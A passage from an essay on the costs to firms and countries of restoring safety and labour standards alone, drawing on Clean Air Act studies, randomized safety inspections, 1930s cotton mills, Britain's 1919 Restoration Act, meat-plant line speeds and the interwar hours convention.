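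In another respect, the plant-level loss overstates what a company would lose. Firms with several plants made roughly 80% of output in the regulated industries, and they could move work from a strict county to one of their own plants in a cleaner county. In the model, these sister plants gained 21.6% in sales, while the plants of unregulated firms gained 5.8%, so companies kept some of the sales that their plants in strict counties lost. A company that restores a standard at all its plants can't move work this way, but its plants also don't lose the sales that would have gone to their sister plants.

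Under the model's assumptions about customers, a seller loses about 4% of its unit sales for each 1% its price rises above its rivals'. The model matches the observed losses if the strict rules lower productivity by about 3.5%. By this rough estimate, a lone firm that passed on a cost increase of that size would sell about 13% fewer units and take in about 10% less money. The loss of business is several times larger than the increase in cost, at least where customers can switch suppliers this easily.

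### Inspections chosen at random

Workplace safety inspections have produced much smaller business losses, perhaps none. California's safety regulator chose some firms in high-injury industries for inspection at random, rather than because of a recent accident or complaint. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been inspected. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Levine and colleagues found no evidence that the inspections reduced sales, employment, credit ratings or the firms' chance of survival. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that several of these measures rose slightly.

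The comparison was less random than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn the inspected firms. They chose the comparison group themselves, matching firms by industry, region and other characteristics. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate in its review of the paper, though it found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

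The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, covering 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival. Serious injuries fell by about 3% at the workplaces chosen for inspection, or by 4% at those inspectors visited, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a larger fall of 9%.

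These results are good evidence that enforcing an ordinary safety rule on one firm need not damage it, but weaker evidence about going first with an expensive standard. The inspected firms' rivals were under the same law and could expect inspections too. In the federal lottery, 24% of the workplaces not chosen had an inspection within the next three years anyway. The difference in strictness was therefore modest, and a change that reduced injuries by only a few per cent probably didn't cost enough to show up in sales. Complying with the Clean Air Act, by contrast, might require a plant to rebuild part of its production line.

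The California firms also recovered some of their spending through lower injury costs. A paper mill that cuts its pollution makes no similar saving, because the benefit of cleaner air goes to its neighbours.

### Do governments lower standards when their rivals do?

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years to test whether competition for investment leads governments to lower labour standards when others do. They found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country tended to lower its own. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the wording of laws, so a government that wants investment can apparently leave its labour code in place and stop enforcing it. The link was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

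Countries responded fairly little to lower standards elsewhere. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, an earlier draft covering 148 developing countries, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) compared each country's standards with an average of the others', giving larger economies more weight. When that average fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, a country lowered its own standards by 3.8%. Because countries influence one another, a simple correlation could not establish who was following whom. Davies and Vadlamannati partly addressed this by using the other countries' characteristics to predict their standards.

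This result concerns how governments behave and doesn't establish that the strict ones lost any investment. Davies and Vadlamannati noted that a race can start merely because politicians believe investors will leave. Their index measures collective rights, such as the rights to strike and join a union, but not working conditions. Janz and Messerschmidt cite earlier warnings against using collective rights as a stand-in for working conditions.

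Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom*, reached a different conclusion. The study looked for downward pressure on a country's labour protections when protections worsened in countries whose firms export similar products. It found no evidence of a race to the bottom in data covering most of the world's states over nearly three decades. The two findings could both be right if governments compete for new factories but do not react to rival exporters. A general race to the bottom in labour rights remains unproven, and the evidence on safety is thinner because there is very little comparable data on working conditions.

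*Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) offers a theoretical reason why the pressure might be uneven. In its model, companies divide production among countries, and each government sets working conditions while taking other countries' rules as given. If a country with very different skills joins the world economy, standards in the existing members rise. If a very similar country joins, they fall, because companies can easily move the same tasks there. The model therefore implies that a garment-producing country faces more pressure to lower its standards from another garment producer than from Germany.

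After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed 1,136 workers in 2013, Bangladesh enforced its safety rules more strictly. Im and McLaren mention an opinion article claiming that Western companies responded by placing orders in Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia instead. This is not a measured effect, and the disaster alone could have driven buyers away.

### The case that strict rules pay

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make firms more productive, and developed the argument with Claas van der Linde in 1995. In their view, pollution is often a sign of waste, such as materials a factory bought but didn't use. Managers overlook many chances to reduce this waste because their time and knowledge are limited. A well-designed rule makes them look for these savings, which can exceed the cost of compliance. The firm may also gain a head start if other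 countries later adopt the same rule. If this is right about a particular standard, the firm that goes first has an advantage.

The safety inspections give this argument some support, since fewer injuries meant lower costs and business didn't suffer. The air rules mostly count against it. Greenstone, List and Syverson found that ozone, particle and sulphur dioxide rules reduced productivity, while carbon monoxide rules appeared to raise it, especially at oil refineries. But in Greenstone's earlier study, carbon monoxide rules had the clearest negative effects on jobs and output, so higher productivity among the surviving plants didn't prevent emitters as a group from losing business. If innovation gradually repaid the cost, the losses should also have shrunk over time, but Curtis and colleagues found large, lasting losses.

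The Clean Air Act is arguably a bad test of Porter's argument. Porter and van der Linde wanted rules that set a goal and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it, but the air rules of this period often required plants to install specific equipment. The studies therefore can't rule out gains from a more flexible rule, though they do make it unwise to assume that a typical strict rule will pay for itself.

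The political scientist David Vogel made a different optimistic argument in *Trading Up* (1995), using California's strict limits on car exhaust as his model. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet its rules. Once it has paid to do so, it may want the same rules at home because they would raise costs for local competitors that don't export. The stricter standard can then spread through trade. This "California effect" works only if the strict market is too valuable to abandon and its government can keep non-compliant goods out.

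The evidence for Vogel's argument is better for products than for how they are made. The apparent race to the top that Aisbett and Silberberger found concerned food and plant health standards. A border inspector can test food for a pesticide but can't tell from a shirt whether the factory had a fire escape. Buyers may still have some influence on working practices. Davies and Vadlamannati cite work by Greenhill and colleagues (2009) that found a California effect in labour rights among trading partners, but criticise it for not accounting for how countries respond to one another's standards.

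Trade may also raise standards by raising incomes. In Im and McLaren's model, every country has stricter standards for working conditions with trade than without it, because better-paid workers place more value on safety and comfort. A government in the model can set too strict a standard, since foreign consumers bear part of the cost. Im and McLaren cite a survey in Indonesia in which workers in textiles and clothing, which had grown with foreign investment, reported improved conditions more often than farm workers did. The survey is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that exposure to competitors doesn't always weaken standards. But the gain from higher incomes doesn't help an individual firm that has to decide this year whether to go first.

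### When the penalty is large

A cost increase that one firm can easily absorb can put another out of business. If a firm sells its product for 100, can't raise the price, and spends 95 to make each unit, a 4.8% fall in productivity raises the unit cost to about 99.8 and removes nearly all the profit. If each unit costs 70 instead, the cost rises to about 73.5 and profit falls by only 12%. Firms with thin margins therefore have the least room to restore a standard alone, unless they can charge more for it.

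Whether firms can charge more depends on how easily customers can find a substitute. In the Clean Air Act model, a firm sells 4% fewer units for each 1% it adds to its price, so a 3.5% price rise reduces its unit sales by about 13%. If the goods were nearly identical and the figure were 10%, the firm would lose about 29% of its sales. If its product were distinctive and the figure were 2%, it would lose about 7%. Steel, paper and a truckload of groceries are closer to the nearly identical goods.

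The loss of sales is also larger when production can move. In the main version of Curtis and colleagues' model, where companies could easily shift work between their own plants, a productivity loss of 3.5% reduced sales in strict areas by 8.3%. When they ran the model again with almost no scope for shifting, a larger productivity loss of 5.1% reduced sales by only 7.1%. Heavy industry has some protection because a company can't move a steel mill, but that protection weakens as the mill wears out and the company decides where to build the next one. A clothing brand that owns no factories can place its next order elsewhere. Production probably moves less easily between countries than within one, so Curtis and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be an upper limit for international relocation.

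Buyers who can't see the safety they are paying for have no reason to accept a higher price. This condition is based more on reasoning than on measurement, since none of these studies compares visible with invisible standards. It fits the air rules, under which two mills could sell identical paper while only one met the stricter limits. A firm may do better if an insurer can see the difference, because lower premiums can offset some of the cost that customers won't cover.

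Competition on speed is the hardest condition to assess from this evidence. Plants in nonattainment counties had to go through longer public and regulatory reviews before expanding, and the delay may have caused some of their lost growth, but the estimates combine that loss with the cost of the equipment. Suppose a product sells steadily for 24 months before something better replaces it. A firm that spends three extra months on safety checks loses an eighth of its sales if customers switch to its product as soon as it arrives. It loses far more if they sign long contracts with the first seller, and a lower price three months later may not win them back. AI developers competing to release the most capable model may face this kind of loss, which can't be estimated from the factory studies.

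## Restoring a standard within one country: industry agreements and laws

A firm that would lose too much by restoring a standard first can ask its rivals to restore it at the same time. A trade association is well placed to organise this, because it already knows the firms and can collect their promises. But it usually can't fine a member that breaks its word, and it has no power over firms that never joined. A government can bind every firm in the country, though it may later exempt some of them. American cotton mills tried an association and then the law within eight years.

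### Cotton mills and night work, 1930–1938

Through the 1920s, American cotton mills made more cloth than they could sell at a good price and kept undercutting one another, in large part because of night work. A mill pays the same interest and rent whether it runs one shift or two. Suppose these fixed costs are $1,000 a week and one shift weaves 10,000 yards. The fixed cost is then 10 cents a yard, but it falls to 5 cents if the mill adds a night shift and doubles its output. A mill that runs at night can therefore undercut one that doesn't. Once most mills run at night, the extra cloth pushes down the price for all of them, and their workers are still working nights.

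Late in 1930, as the Depression deepened, the Cotton-Textile Institute, the industry's national association, asked mills to stop employing women and minors at night. Much of the men's work depended on jobs that women did, and hiring men for those jobs would have cost more, so the institute expected many mills to stop running at night altogether. It presented the plan as a humanitarian measure, which was good publicity and also mattered legally, because competitors who openly agreed to produce less risked prosecution under the antitrust laws.

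The institute mainly had southern mills in mind. Unions and state labour laws restrained northeastern mills much more than southern ones, so for many southern mills this standard would have been new. The competitive problem was the same as in a restoration, since a mill that was alone in giving up its night shift would have had higher costs per yard than neighbours that kept theirs.

The plan had wide support at first, and by December 1930 a majority of the mills had agreed to it, according to a New Zealand newspaper item, *America's Cotton Industry*. Some people in the trade wanted to go further. JTA's *Samuel Lamport Backs Cotton Industry Fight on Evils* reported that the industrialist Samuel Lamport told the firms that bought and finished the mills' cloth about a campaign to limit working hours in every mill, and argued that it made economic as well as humanitarian sense.

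Majority support was apparently not enough. In 1933 the institute's directors backed a broader plan to limit workers to 40 hours a week and mills to 80, in effect two shifts. Time magazine reported that George Sloan, the institute's head, could find support from the owners of only 10 million of the industry's 30 million spindles, the spinning equipment by which it measured capacity. Sloan said he would turn to President Roosevelt and the New Deal for help once he had 20 million.

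The two pledges were different, so the drop from a majority of mills to a third of spindles doesn't prove that mills had abandoned their 1930 promise. But the institute probably wouldn't have needed another plan if the first had cured overproduction. The first plan was weak because a mill that hadn't signed could sell its night output for more than before if the mills that signed closed at night and cloth became scarcer. The institute could do little about this. Fear of an antitrust case made it awkward even to call the plan a limit on output, let alone to punish a mill for producing too much.

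The mills also had many rivals to watch, which made a promise among them much harder to check than one among five firms. *Wages in Cotton-Goods Manufacturing* (Hinrichs, 1938) reports that the census counted 1,223 cotton manufacturing establishments with 383,002 wage earners in 1935.

In the summer of 1933, the National Industrial Recovery Act allowed an industry to draft a code of conduct that the government could make binding on all its firms. The cotton code took effect in July. Hinrichs, chief economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared hourly pay in southern mills in July and August, as the working week fell from 54 hours to 40. After that cut, a worker needed 35% more per hour to earn the same weekly wage. A mill would probably not have offered this raise alone while its neighbours kept the 54-hour week.

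The code also set a minimum wage but exempted learners and some unskilled jobs, so a manager could reduce his wage bill by calling more of his workers learners. Hinrichs tracked the proportion of learners from July 1933, when the code took effect, until April 1937.

The code lasted less than two years. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the system of codes in a poultry case, *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, and the mills were free to compete on hours and wages again. Hinrichs recorded plants that cut wages between April 1937 and August 1938. The economy was in a sharp recession for much of that time, so competition without a code was probably not the only cause. A binding minimum wage would still have limited the cuts. In 1938 Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which set a national minimum wage and required extra pay for overtime. Hinrichs wrote his survey for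 the first industry committee appointed under the act, and more than half of the workers the committee covered were in cotton.

### Do firms ask for rules in order to hurt their rivals?

Some economists distrust a firm that asks for a rule. If a rule costs the firm 1 and its rivals 5, the firm may profit from it even if it makes nobody safer, because the rivals have to raise their prices by more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Yandle (2008), in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors*, gives the example of Magna Carta's standard for woven cloth, which matched the looms of London's weavers and no others.

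Under Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", lasting consumer and environmental rules tend to have two groups of supporters, one with a moral argument and one that expects to make money. The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which pleased both churches and illegal sellers.

The 1930 cotton plan fits this theory well, although there was also a real humanitarian case for ending night work by women and children. A northern mill that already closed at night would have given up nothing, while a southern mill with two equal shifts might have lost half its output. The women on those shifts also stood to lose their jobs.

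The code of 1933 is a less clear example. Its limits applied to men as well as women, and to every mill. The burden was still uneven, because a mill coming down from 54 hours had to cut more than one already on a shorter week. But even a mill that had to cut its hours a lot could gain if other mills also produced less and cloth sold for more. This suggests a different selfish motive, that of a cartel, whose members all restrict output at their customers' expense. Yandle warns that regulation can work this way, and the institute's long campaign against overproduction is a good reason to suspect it here.

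People who make this objection often worry about small firms. In the cotton industry, the clearest division was between the North and the South, and it's uncertain whether small mills did worse than large ones.

A mill owner might therefore have supported the limits to weaken southern competitors, to raise the price of cloth, or to get out of a contest he disliked but couldn't leave on his own. A national majority doesn't show which of these motives owners had. Signatures from southern mills with busy night shifts would be the best evidence for the last motive, because those mills had the most to give up.

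A rule can still do what its honest supporters want when others support it for selfish reasons, since a child who no longer works at night is better off whoever lobbied for the change. The motives matter more for how a government writes the rule. Like Porter, Yandle prefers performance standards, which set a result, to rules that prescribe particular equipment. He also warns that owners of existing plants may push for stricter standards on new ones. In his view, letting an industry draft its own code, as the 1933 law did, is risky. His examples show that firms can use rules against their rivals, but he picked them to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often this happens. Critics now raise the same objection when AI companies ask for regulation.

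### Britain's return to pre-war workshop rules, 1919

Before Britain's old workshop rules were fully suspended, the government had promised a law to restore them. In March 1915 it made two agreements with the trade unions, known as the Treasury agreements, under which workers in war industries would give up rules that slowed production. The Munitions of War Act followed later that year and, according to UK Parliament's *Munitions of War Act 1915*, made strikes in war industries illegal and restricted workers' freedom to leave their jobs. In return, ministers pledged to restore the old rules after the war.

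These were mainly trade-union practices and only partly about safety. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (1989), a history of the resulting Act, lists manning arrangements, closed-shop agreements, restrictions on overtime, and apprenticeship rules. Limits on overtime reduce fatigue, and rules on how many people work a machine may prevent accidents. A closed shop, where the employer may hire only union members, protects the union's bargaining power and has little to do with safety. The case is useful here because many competing employers all had to return to stricter rules after an emergency.

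The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act received royal assent on 15 August 1919, nine months after the armistice. Its main clause, as printed in Hansard (1919), gave employers two months to restore any practice they had abandoned because of the war and required them to keep it for a year after that. An employer who waited until the deadline in mid-October 1919 was therefore free of the obligation a year later.

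The Act also covered factories that had opened during the war. They had no old practices to restore, so they had to adopt those of the most similar pre-war establishments. Without this clause, an employer with a wartime factory could have kept the relaxed rules and undercut older firms. However, Sir Robert Horne, the Minister of Labour, told the Commons that the bill did not apply to entirely new industries.

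Restoring the old practices also required knowing what they were. During the war, the Ministry of Munitions had told employers to report each departure from them, and the unions published advice on keeping such records. The Act still anticipated disputes. Under its text, reprinted in Wolfe's *Labour supply and regulation* (1923), a tribunal could explain an employer's obligation instead of penalising him if he had genuinely misunderstood which customs a newer factory had to adopt.

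The old rules protected skilled men partly by keeping other people out of their jobs. In the Commons debate, members proposed amendments to protect the employment of women and discharged soldiers, but the Speaker doubted or ruled out those that conflicted with the bill's purpose. In Hansard's *Disabled ex-service men employment*, Viscount Curzon complained in February 1920 that an employer had been fined for hiring disabled ex-servicemen, even though he had paid them more than the union's district rate. Horne refused to amend the Act because it fulfilled promises that successive ministers had made to the unions. As with the cotton plan, workers with little say in the restored standard bore part of the burden.

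Special tribunals left over from the war heard the complaints. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* reports one fine of £50 and, citing a history of wartime industry on the Clyde, gives a count of 25 complaints. A union accused a Glasgow box maker of keeping women in jobs men had held before the war, but the case ended in the employer's favour. After another appeal went against the unions, Sir David Shackleton, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Labour, admitted privately that the decision was "not in harmony with the promises" made to them.

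A low number of complaints could mean that employers obeyed or that unions saw little point in complaining. The historian G. D. H. Cole favoured the first explanation, writing that the unions had campaigned so vigorously during the war that employers found it easiest to let the old customs return. W. J. Reader, who wrote a history of the Weir engineering group, likewise thought that employers preferred the old arrangements to a fight with skilled workers over new mass-production methods. But Reader believed that this had put the industry at a disadvantage against foreign firms, and *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* notes that his interpretation conflicts with Cole's. An Act that bound British factories could remove the advantage one had over another, but not the advantage of a rival in Germany or America.

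The Act also allowed the unions to trade the old rules away. An employer had a defence if he could prove that the union whose custom it was had agreed to the change. A union could therefore give up a restriction it no longer valued in exchange for better pay, which made the law a bargaining tool, as the title of the 1989 history suggests. This arrangement suits a rule that exists for the union's benefit, but it would be dangerous for a rule that protects outsiders, such as the other drivers on a road, who aren't present at the negotiations.

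Parliament returned to the subject during the Second World War. Hansard lists debates on a Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Bill in the Commons on 3 February 1942 and in the Lords on 18 February, more than three years before the war ended. In the First World War, workers had given up their rules relying on a pledge, and then had to wait for an Act. Parliament gave them more reason to believe that the relaxation would be temporary by taking up the bill so early in the second war.

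### Faster lines in American meat plants

In a slaughterhouse, carcasses move along a line past workers who repeat the same few cuts and a government inspector. A plant that speeds up the line produces more meat in the same building, but may also wear out its workers' hands and shoulders faster. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, sets the maximum speeds. The limit for pork was 1,106 hogs an hour until October 2019, when FSIS abolished it for plants that joined a new inspection system.

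The United Food and Commercial Workers Union sued. On 31 March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the part of the new rule that had abolished the limit, and on 30 June the limit became mandatory again for every plant in the system.

The restored limit didn't last, partly because of the court's reasoning. According to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), the court objected that the agency had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The judge had not decided that faster lines were dangerous, so the agency could try again if it dealt with the omission. In November 2021 it announced a trial in which plants could apply for waivers while researchers studied the effect on workers. It granted the first waiver in March 2022, about eight months after the limit had returned.

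Six plants received waivers that year, with maximum speeds of 1,206 to 1,450 hogs an hour. Together they slaughtered about 19% of the country's market hogs in 2024. The waivers were due to expire in January 2025, but FSIS extended them until May, and in April it extended them again for as long as it took to write a new rule. In February 2026 it proposed abolishing the limit again.

A plant that returned from 1,450 hogs an hour to 1,106 would lose 24% of its maximum output, while one returning from 1,206 would lose 8%. If all six plants normally ran at speeds in this range, the national loss would be roughly 2% to 5% of hogs slaughtered, before other plants took up any of the work. The National Pork Producers Council, which represents hog farmers, claimed in DTN's *USDA Allows Faster Processing Speeds* (2025) that without the waivers some producers could have lost nearly $10 more on each animal.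 This kind of loss is plausible, because farmers have to accept lower prices when plants have less capacity for the hogs on offer, but the figure is a lobby's estimate for some of its members.

The Food Safety and Inspection Service estimated that abolishing the limit would benefit the industry by $262 million a year, within a range of $111 million to $418 million. Its summary lists about $10 million in costs to the industry and no cost for injuries to workers.

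Many plants may not want the extra speed. In the five pork plants that tested the new system before 2019, lines ran at an average of 1,099 hogs an hour, according to Food Manufacturing's *Pork Slaughter Rule Changes Give Plants More Responsibility*. That was faster than the 977 typical under the old system but just below the old limit, although at least one of the five ran well above it. As with the truckers' waiver, returning to the old limit would mainly hurt the firms best able to run faster than it allows.

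Poultry plants have had unequal rules for longer. In a pilot that began in 1997, FSIS let 20 chicken plants run faster than others, at up to 175 birds a minute. It proposed 175 as the general limit for its new poultry inspection system but settled on 140 in 2014, according to law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *USDA proposes to increase line speeds*. The 20 pilot plants kept the higher speed through waivers. When the government announced in 2025 that it would rewrite the rules, The National Provisioner's *USDA to alleviate line speed regulations for poultry and pork processing* included an industry complaint that waivers had caused "a competitive disadvantage for those without them". A plant limited to 140 birds a minute would have to run its line 25% longer to match the output of one running at 175.

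One would expect this complaint from strict firms with relaxed rivals. But the industry asked FSIS to allow faster lines for everyone rather than to withdraw the waivers, which would also have made competition equal. The Meat Institute, which represents packers and processors, said in DTN's *USDA Proposes New Line Speeds Rule* (2026) that it had supported such changes through four administrations, so its members' preference for speed didn't begin with the waivers.

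Schelling's hockey players would all have been safer if the league had made them wear helmets. In meatpacking, the workers suffer the injuries and the company bears only part of the cost, so it may prefer an industry in which every line is fast to one in which every line is slow. If so, the companies don't share the players' problem, and a trade association has no reason to organise a return to the old limit. In pork, the union had to force that return on the companies.

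Whether faster lines hurt workers is less clear than either side suggests. Researchers hired by FSIS measured workload, pain and air quality among 574 workers in the six pork plants. In five plants, faster lines either reduced the risk of muscle and joint disorders or had no effect on it, and in the sixth the risk rose. The number of pieces each worker handled per minute mattered more than line speed. A plant that speeds up from 1,106 hogs an hour to 1,450 can keep each worker's pace the same by putting about 31% more people on the job.

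These plants were not typical, however, because to qualify for the trial each had to have gone three years without a citation from the federal workplace safety regulator. The union also reads the evidence differently. Its vice president, Mark Lauritsen, said in The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* that the government's studies had found a greater risk at higher speeds. In the separate poultry study, 81% of the workers evaluated were at high risk of such disorders, and those who handled more birds per minute were at greater risk. This again suggests that the risk depends on each worker's pace, which rises with line speed unless the company hires more workers.

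A limit on pieces per worker would therefore protect people more directly than a limit on hogs per hour, and would be closer to the performance standards that Yandle prefers. FSIS says it has no authority to set one because another agency is responsible for worker safety. It also proposes to drop the requirement that plants in the new pork system declare each year that they monitor working conditions. The Safe Food Coalition objected in its *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) that plants would gain unlimited speed without any new safeguards for workers or food.

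FSIS defends the proposal on food safety grounds. Under the waivers, 1.63% of carcass samples tested positive for salmonella, almost the same as the 1.66% in a national survey from 2010–2011. But that survey is a poor comparison for plants operating more than a decade later. FSIS also found that the six plants broke general sanitation rules much less often than large plants under the traditional system. This was also true before the waivers, which suggests that the plants were simply well run.

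The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026) still described the poultry change as a proposal in May 2026, and neither the pork nor the poultry rule appears to have become final by early October. The old limits therefore still apply to plants without waivers, while their rivals with waivers can run faster. In a statement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026), the Department of Agriculture called this "a patchwork of waivers, pilots, and temporary measures" and offered permanent rules as the solution, using years of exceptions as a reason to give up the standard.

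The chicken industry also points to foreign competition. The National Chicken Council says that plants in Canada, Germany and Brazil run at more than 200 birds a minute, according to Food Dive, a trade news site. Debbie Berkowitz, a former chief of staff at the workplace safety regulator, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the companies want to get more work out of people who are already exhausted. Both claims could be true. Foreign line speeds alone don't prove that American plants are losing sales, since wages, feed and transport also affect the price of chicken. If they are, withdrawing every waiver would put them on equal terms with one another but not with their foreign competitors.

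## Restoring a standard by treaty: working hours and ship loading

A government can try to bind competitors abroad by persuading other governments to adopt the same rule, usually by treaty. Governments tried this between the world wars for factory hours and ship loading. Britain, France and Germany spent most of the 1920s discussing a treaty on hours without binding themselves to one another. About 30 countries met in London in 1930 and agreed on a treaty on ship loading. The United States suspended it during the Second World War but returned to it a few months after the fighting stopped.

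### The Washington Hours Convention

The peace treaty of 1919 set the eight-hour day or 48-hour week as a goal for countries that had not yet reached it. Later that year the International Labour Organization (ILO), which the treaty had created, held its first conference in Washington. The ILO's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* turned the goal into a treaty for industrial workplaces. A country that ratified (formally accepted) the convention would have to make its own law comply.

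The 48-hour week was new to much of industry, so adopting it wasn't always a restoration. But hours had fallen across Europe since the war, and by 1928 British cotton employers were asking to lengthen the week from 48 hours to 52¼, which would have given them about 9% more working time from the same mills. The treaty could also have protected a standard that some employers wanted to relax.

A country that cut hours alone could put its factories at the same disadvantage as a cotton mill that closed at night. In December 1925 an MP urged the government to promote ratification, partly for "the prevention of unfair competition in trade" (Hansard, 1925).

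Britain's delegates in Washington all supported the convention, including the employers' representatives. George Barnes, who represented the government, had instructions to vote for it, according to a Commons speech in Hansard (1925). Tom Shaw, a Labour politician who had chaired the committee on hours, said in a debate printed in Hansard (1928) that the workers' delegates had dropped some demands because the British representatives warned that they could not otherwise guarantee their government's support. The conference therefore accepted a weaker text partly to win Britain's support, before Britain had bound itself to anything.

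By July 1921 the government had drawn back from legislating on the convention. Ministers had proposed that the Commons declare such legislation "not expedient in existing circumstances", and then put forward a vaguer motion approving their policy on all the Washington agreements (Hansard, 1921). Six years later the national employers' confederation claimed that Parliament had decided in 1921 not to ratify, but an MP quoted in Hansard (1927) objected that the motion contained no such decision.

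### Each government waits for the others

In 1924 governments still disagreed about what some of the clauses meant. Shaw, by then Minister of Labour, met his Belgian, French and German counterparts in Bern, and they went through the text clause by clause. By his account, they found nothing that prevented ratification. His government also introduced a bill to ratify the convention but lost office before the end of the year.

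Shaw's Conservative successor, Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland, told the Commons in June 1925 that he was in informal contact with other ministers and that such exchanges took time, according to Hansard. In 1926 he met the labour ministers of Belgium, France, Germany and Italy in London, and the five agreed on conclusions. That December a junior minister said the government would consider the results as soon as it conveniently could (Hansard, 1926).

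The Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, had promised that Britain would ratify if the governments reached complete agreement, but only once it was "convinced that we all mean the same thing". This condition was unusually loose because a foreign government had no way to prove that the British cabinet was convinced, even if it produced a signed document proving its own ratification.

The dispute over French law illustrates the problem. France already had an eight-hour law, but its Minister of Labour said in Bern that the law didn't fully match the convention and would have to change. According to Shaw, France would ratify together with Germany and Britain and then amend its law. In February 1927, however, Steel-Maitland told the Commons that the French minister did not intend to put a stricter law before parliament.

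Both accounts could be true. France didn't plan to tighten its law before ratification, and British ministers took the lack of a French bill as a sign that France would ratify without changing its law. Britain was therefore waiting for evidence that France would provide only after Britain had ratified.

Governments can avoid restoring a standard alone by making their laws conditional on one another. Suppose France, Germany and Britain each pass a law that takes effect once the other two have passed similar laws, and each accepts the others' conditional laws as sufficient. All three laws then take effect when the third parliament passes its own, so no country is strict alone. But if each insists that the others first bind themselves unconditionally, all three can wait forever. And if Britain declines to pass a law, the French and German laws never take effect.

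A promise to ratify only after every rival has done so can also easily fail to take effect. If four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of ratifying, the chance that all four ratify is about 41%. If a country promised to join once any three of the four had ratified, the chance of meeting that condition would be about 82%. The country might have to accept one rival working under the relaxed standard, which might be reasonable if that rival is small.

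In March 1938, more than 18 years after the Washington conference, some ratifications of the hours convention were still conditional. A British minister reported that 18 countries had ratified it outright and four conditionally (Hansard, 1938). The MP who had requested these figures then asked on what conditions Germany would agree.

Belgium ratified the Washington Convention after the London meeting, without waiting for its larger neighbours, and the British list of 1938 includes it among the countries that had attached no condition. Soudan (1926), in *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention de Washington*, told the Belgian chamber that the bill merely revived one the government had introduced in March 1921. Belgian manufacturers also competed with French and German ones, so a country in that position could evidently go ahead, although it's unclear what doing so cost the manufacturers.

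### Why Britain refused

Some of the reasons British ministers gave had nothing to do with foreign competitors. The main one, according to an MP in Hansard (1926), was the difficulty of including railway and transport workers in a 48-hour week. Another speaker, in an undated debate in Hansard, recalled that the main objection had been existing agreements on the railways. British train drivers do not compete with German ones, so ratification by Germany could not have removed this difficulty. Governments would have had to agree on what the treaty allowed, and the second speaker thought they had since done so.

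Ministers also complained that the delegates in Washington had worked in a hurry and produced a flawed text. Shaw replied by naming the British employers who had helped draft it, including the deputy general manager of the London and North Western Railway, who presumably understood railway working hours.

Britain had earlier hoped for a different text, but the ILO refused to start work on a new convention because some countries had already ratified the existing one. Early ratification thus made it harder to revise the treaty to suit countries that had not ratified it. By 1928 the British government was again calling for revision, which Shaw took to mean that the convention was dead.

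Other objections did concern competition. Ministers doubted that foreign governments would apply the convention as strictly as Britain would. If they were right, British firms would be at a competitive disadvantage under the treaty that was supposed to prevent one. Shaw thought the fear insulting and mistaken. He had toured cotton mills in the Vosges, in eastern France, the previous summer and found people working the same hours as in Lancashire mills at full time.

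Shaw also thought that Britain had more to gain from the treaty than any other country. Before 1914 it had the shortest hours and highest wages in Europe, so a common limit would have required larger cuts from most of its competitors. By this reasoning, British exporters should have lobbied for the treaty, but the employers' confederation published a statement against it after the London meeting. The government then moved away from ratification, and the cotton employers asked for their 52¼ hours.

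Shaw took this sequence as proof that the employers had told ministers what to do. The sequence is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it, and Shaw was an opposition politician defending a treaty he had helped to write. A junior minister gave the government's more cautious account in Hansard (1928). He said that nobody had told the London meeting that Britain couldn't ratify, and that he knew of no disagreement about the text of its conclusions, but that Steel-Maitland had expressed "considerable doubt".

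In 1926 Britain had the chance to accept a rule that would also have bound its rivals, and did not take it, which suggests that fear of those rivals was not the only obstacle. Ministers may have doubted that the rule would bind France and Germany in practice, as their remarks about French law suggest. Or British employers may have wanted the freedom to work longer hours whatever foreigners did, which would fit the cotton demand.

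Supporters of the convention blamed Britain for its failure. The MP quoted from 1926 said that Britain's refusal had deterred other countries, and Shaw claimed that Britain alone had caused the treaty to fail. They probably overstated Britain's influence, since Shaw conceded that Germany might have held out for some months or a year after Britain ratified. But France had tied its decision to Britain's, so it would keep waiting as long as Britain refused, whatever Germany did. France behaved like a country in an assurance game, willing to be strict if enough others were, while Britain may not have wanted the same outcome.

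### The line on the hull

A load line is a mark on a ship's side that shows how deep the ship may sit in the water. Loading past the line lets an owner carry more freight on each voyage, but it reduces the freeboard (the height of the side between the water and the deck) and makes the ship more likely to sink in heavy seas.

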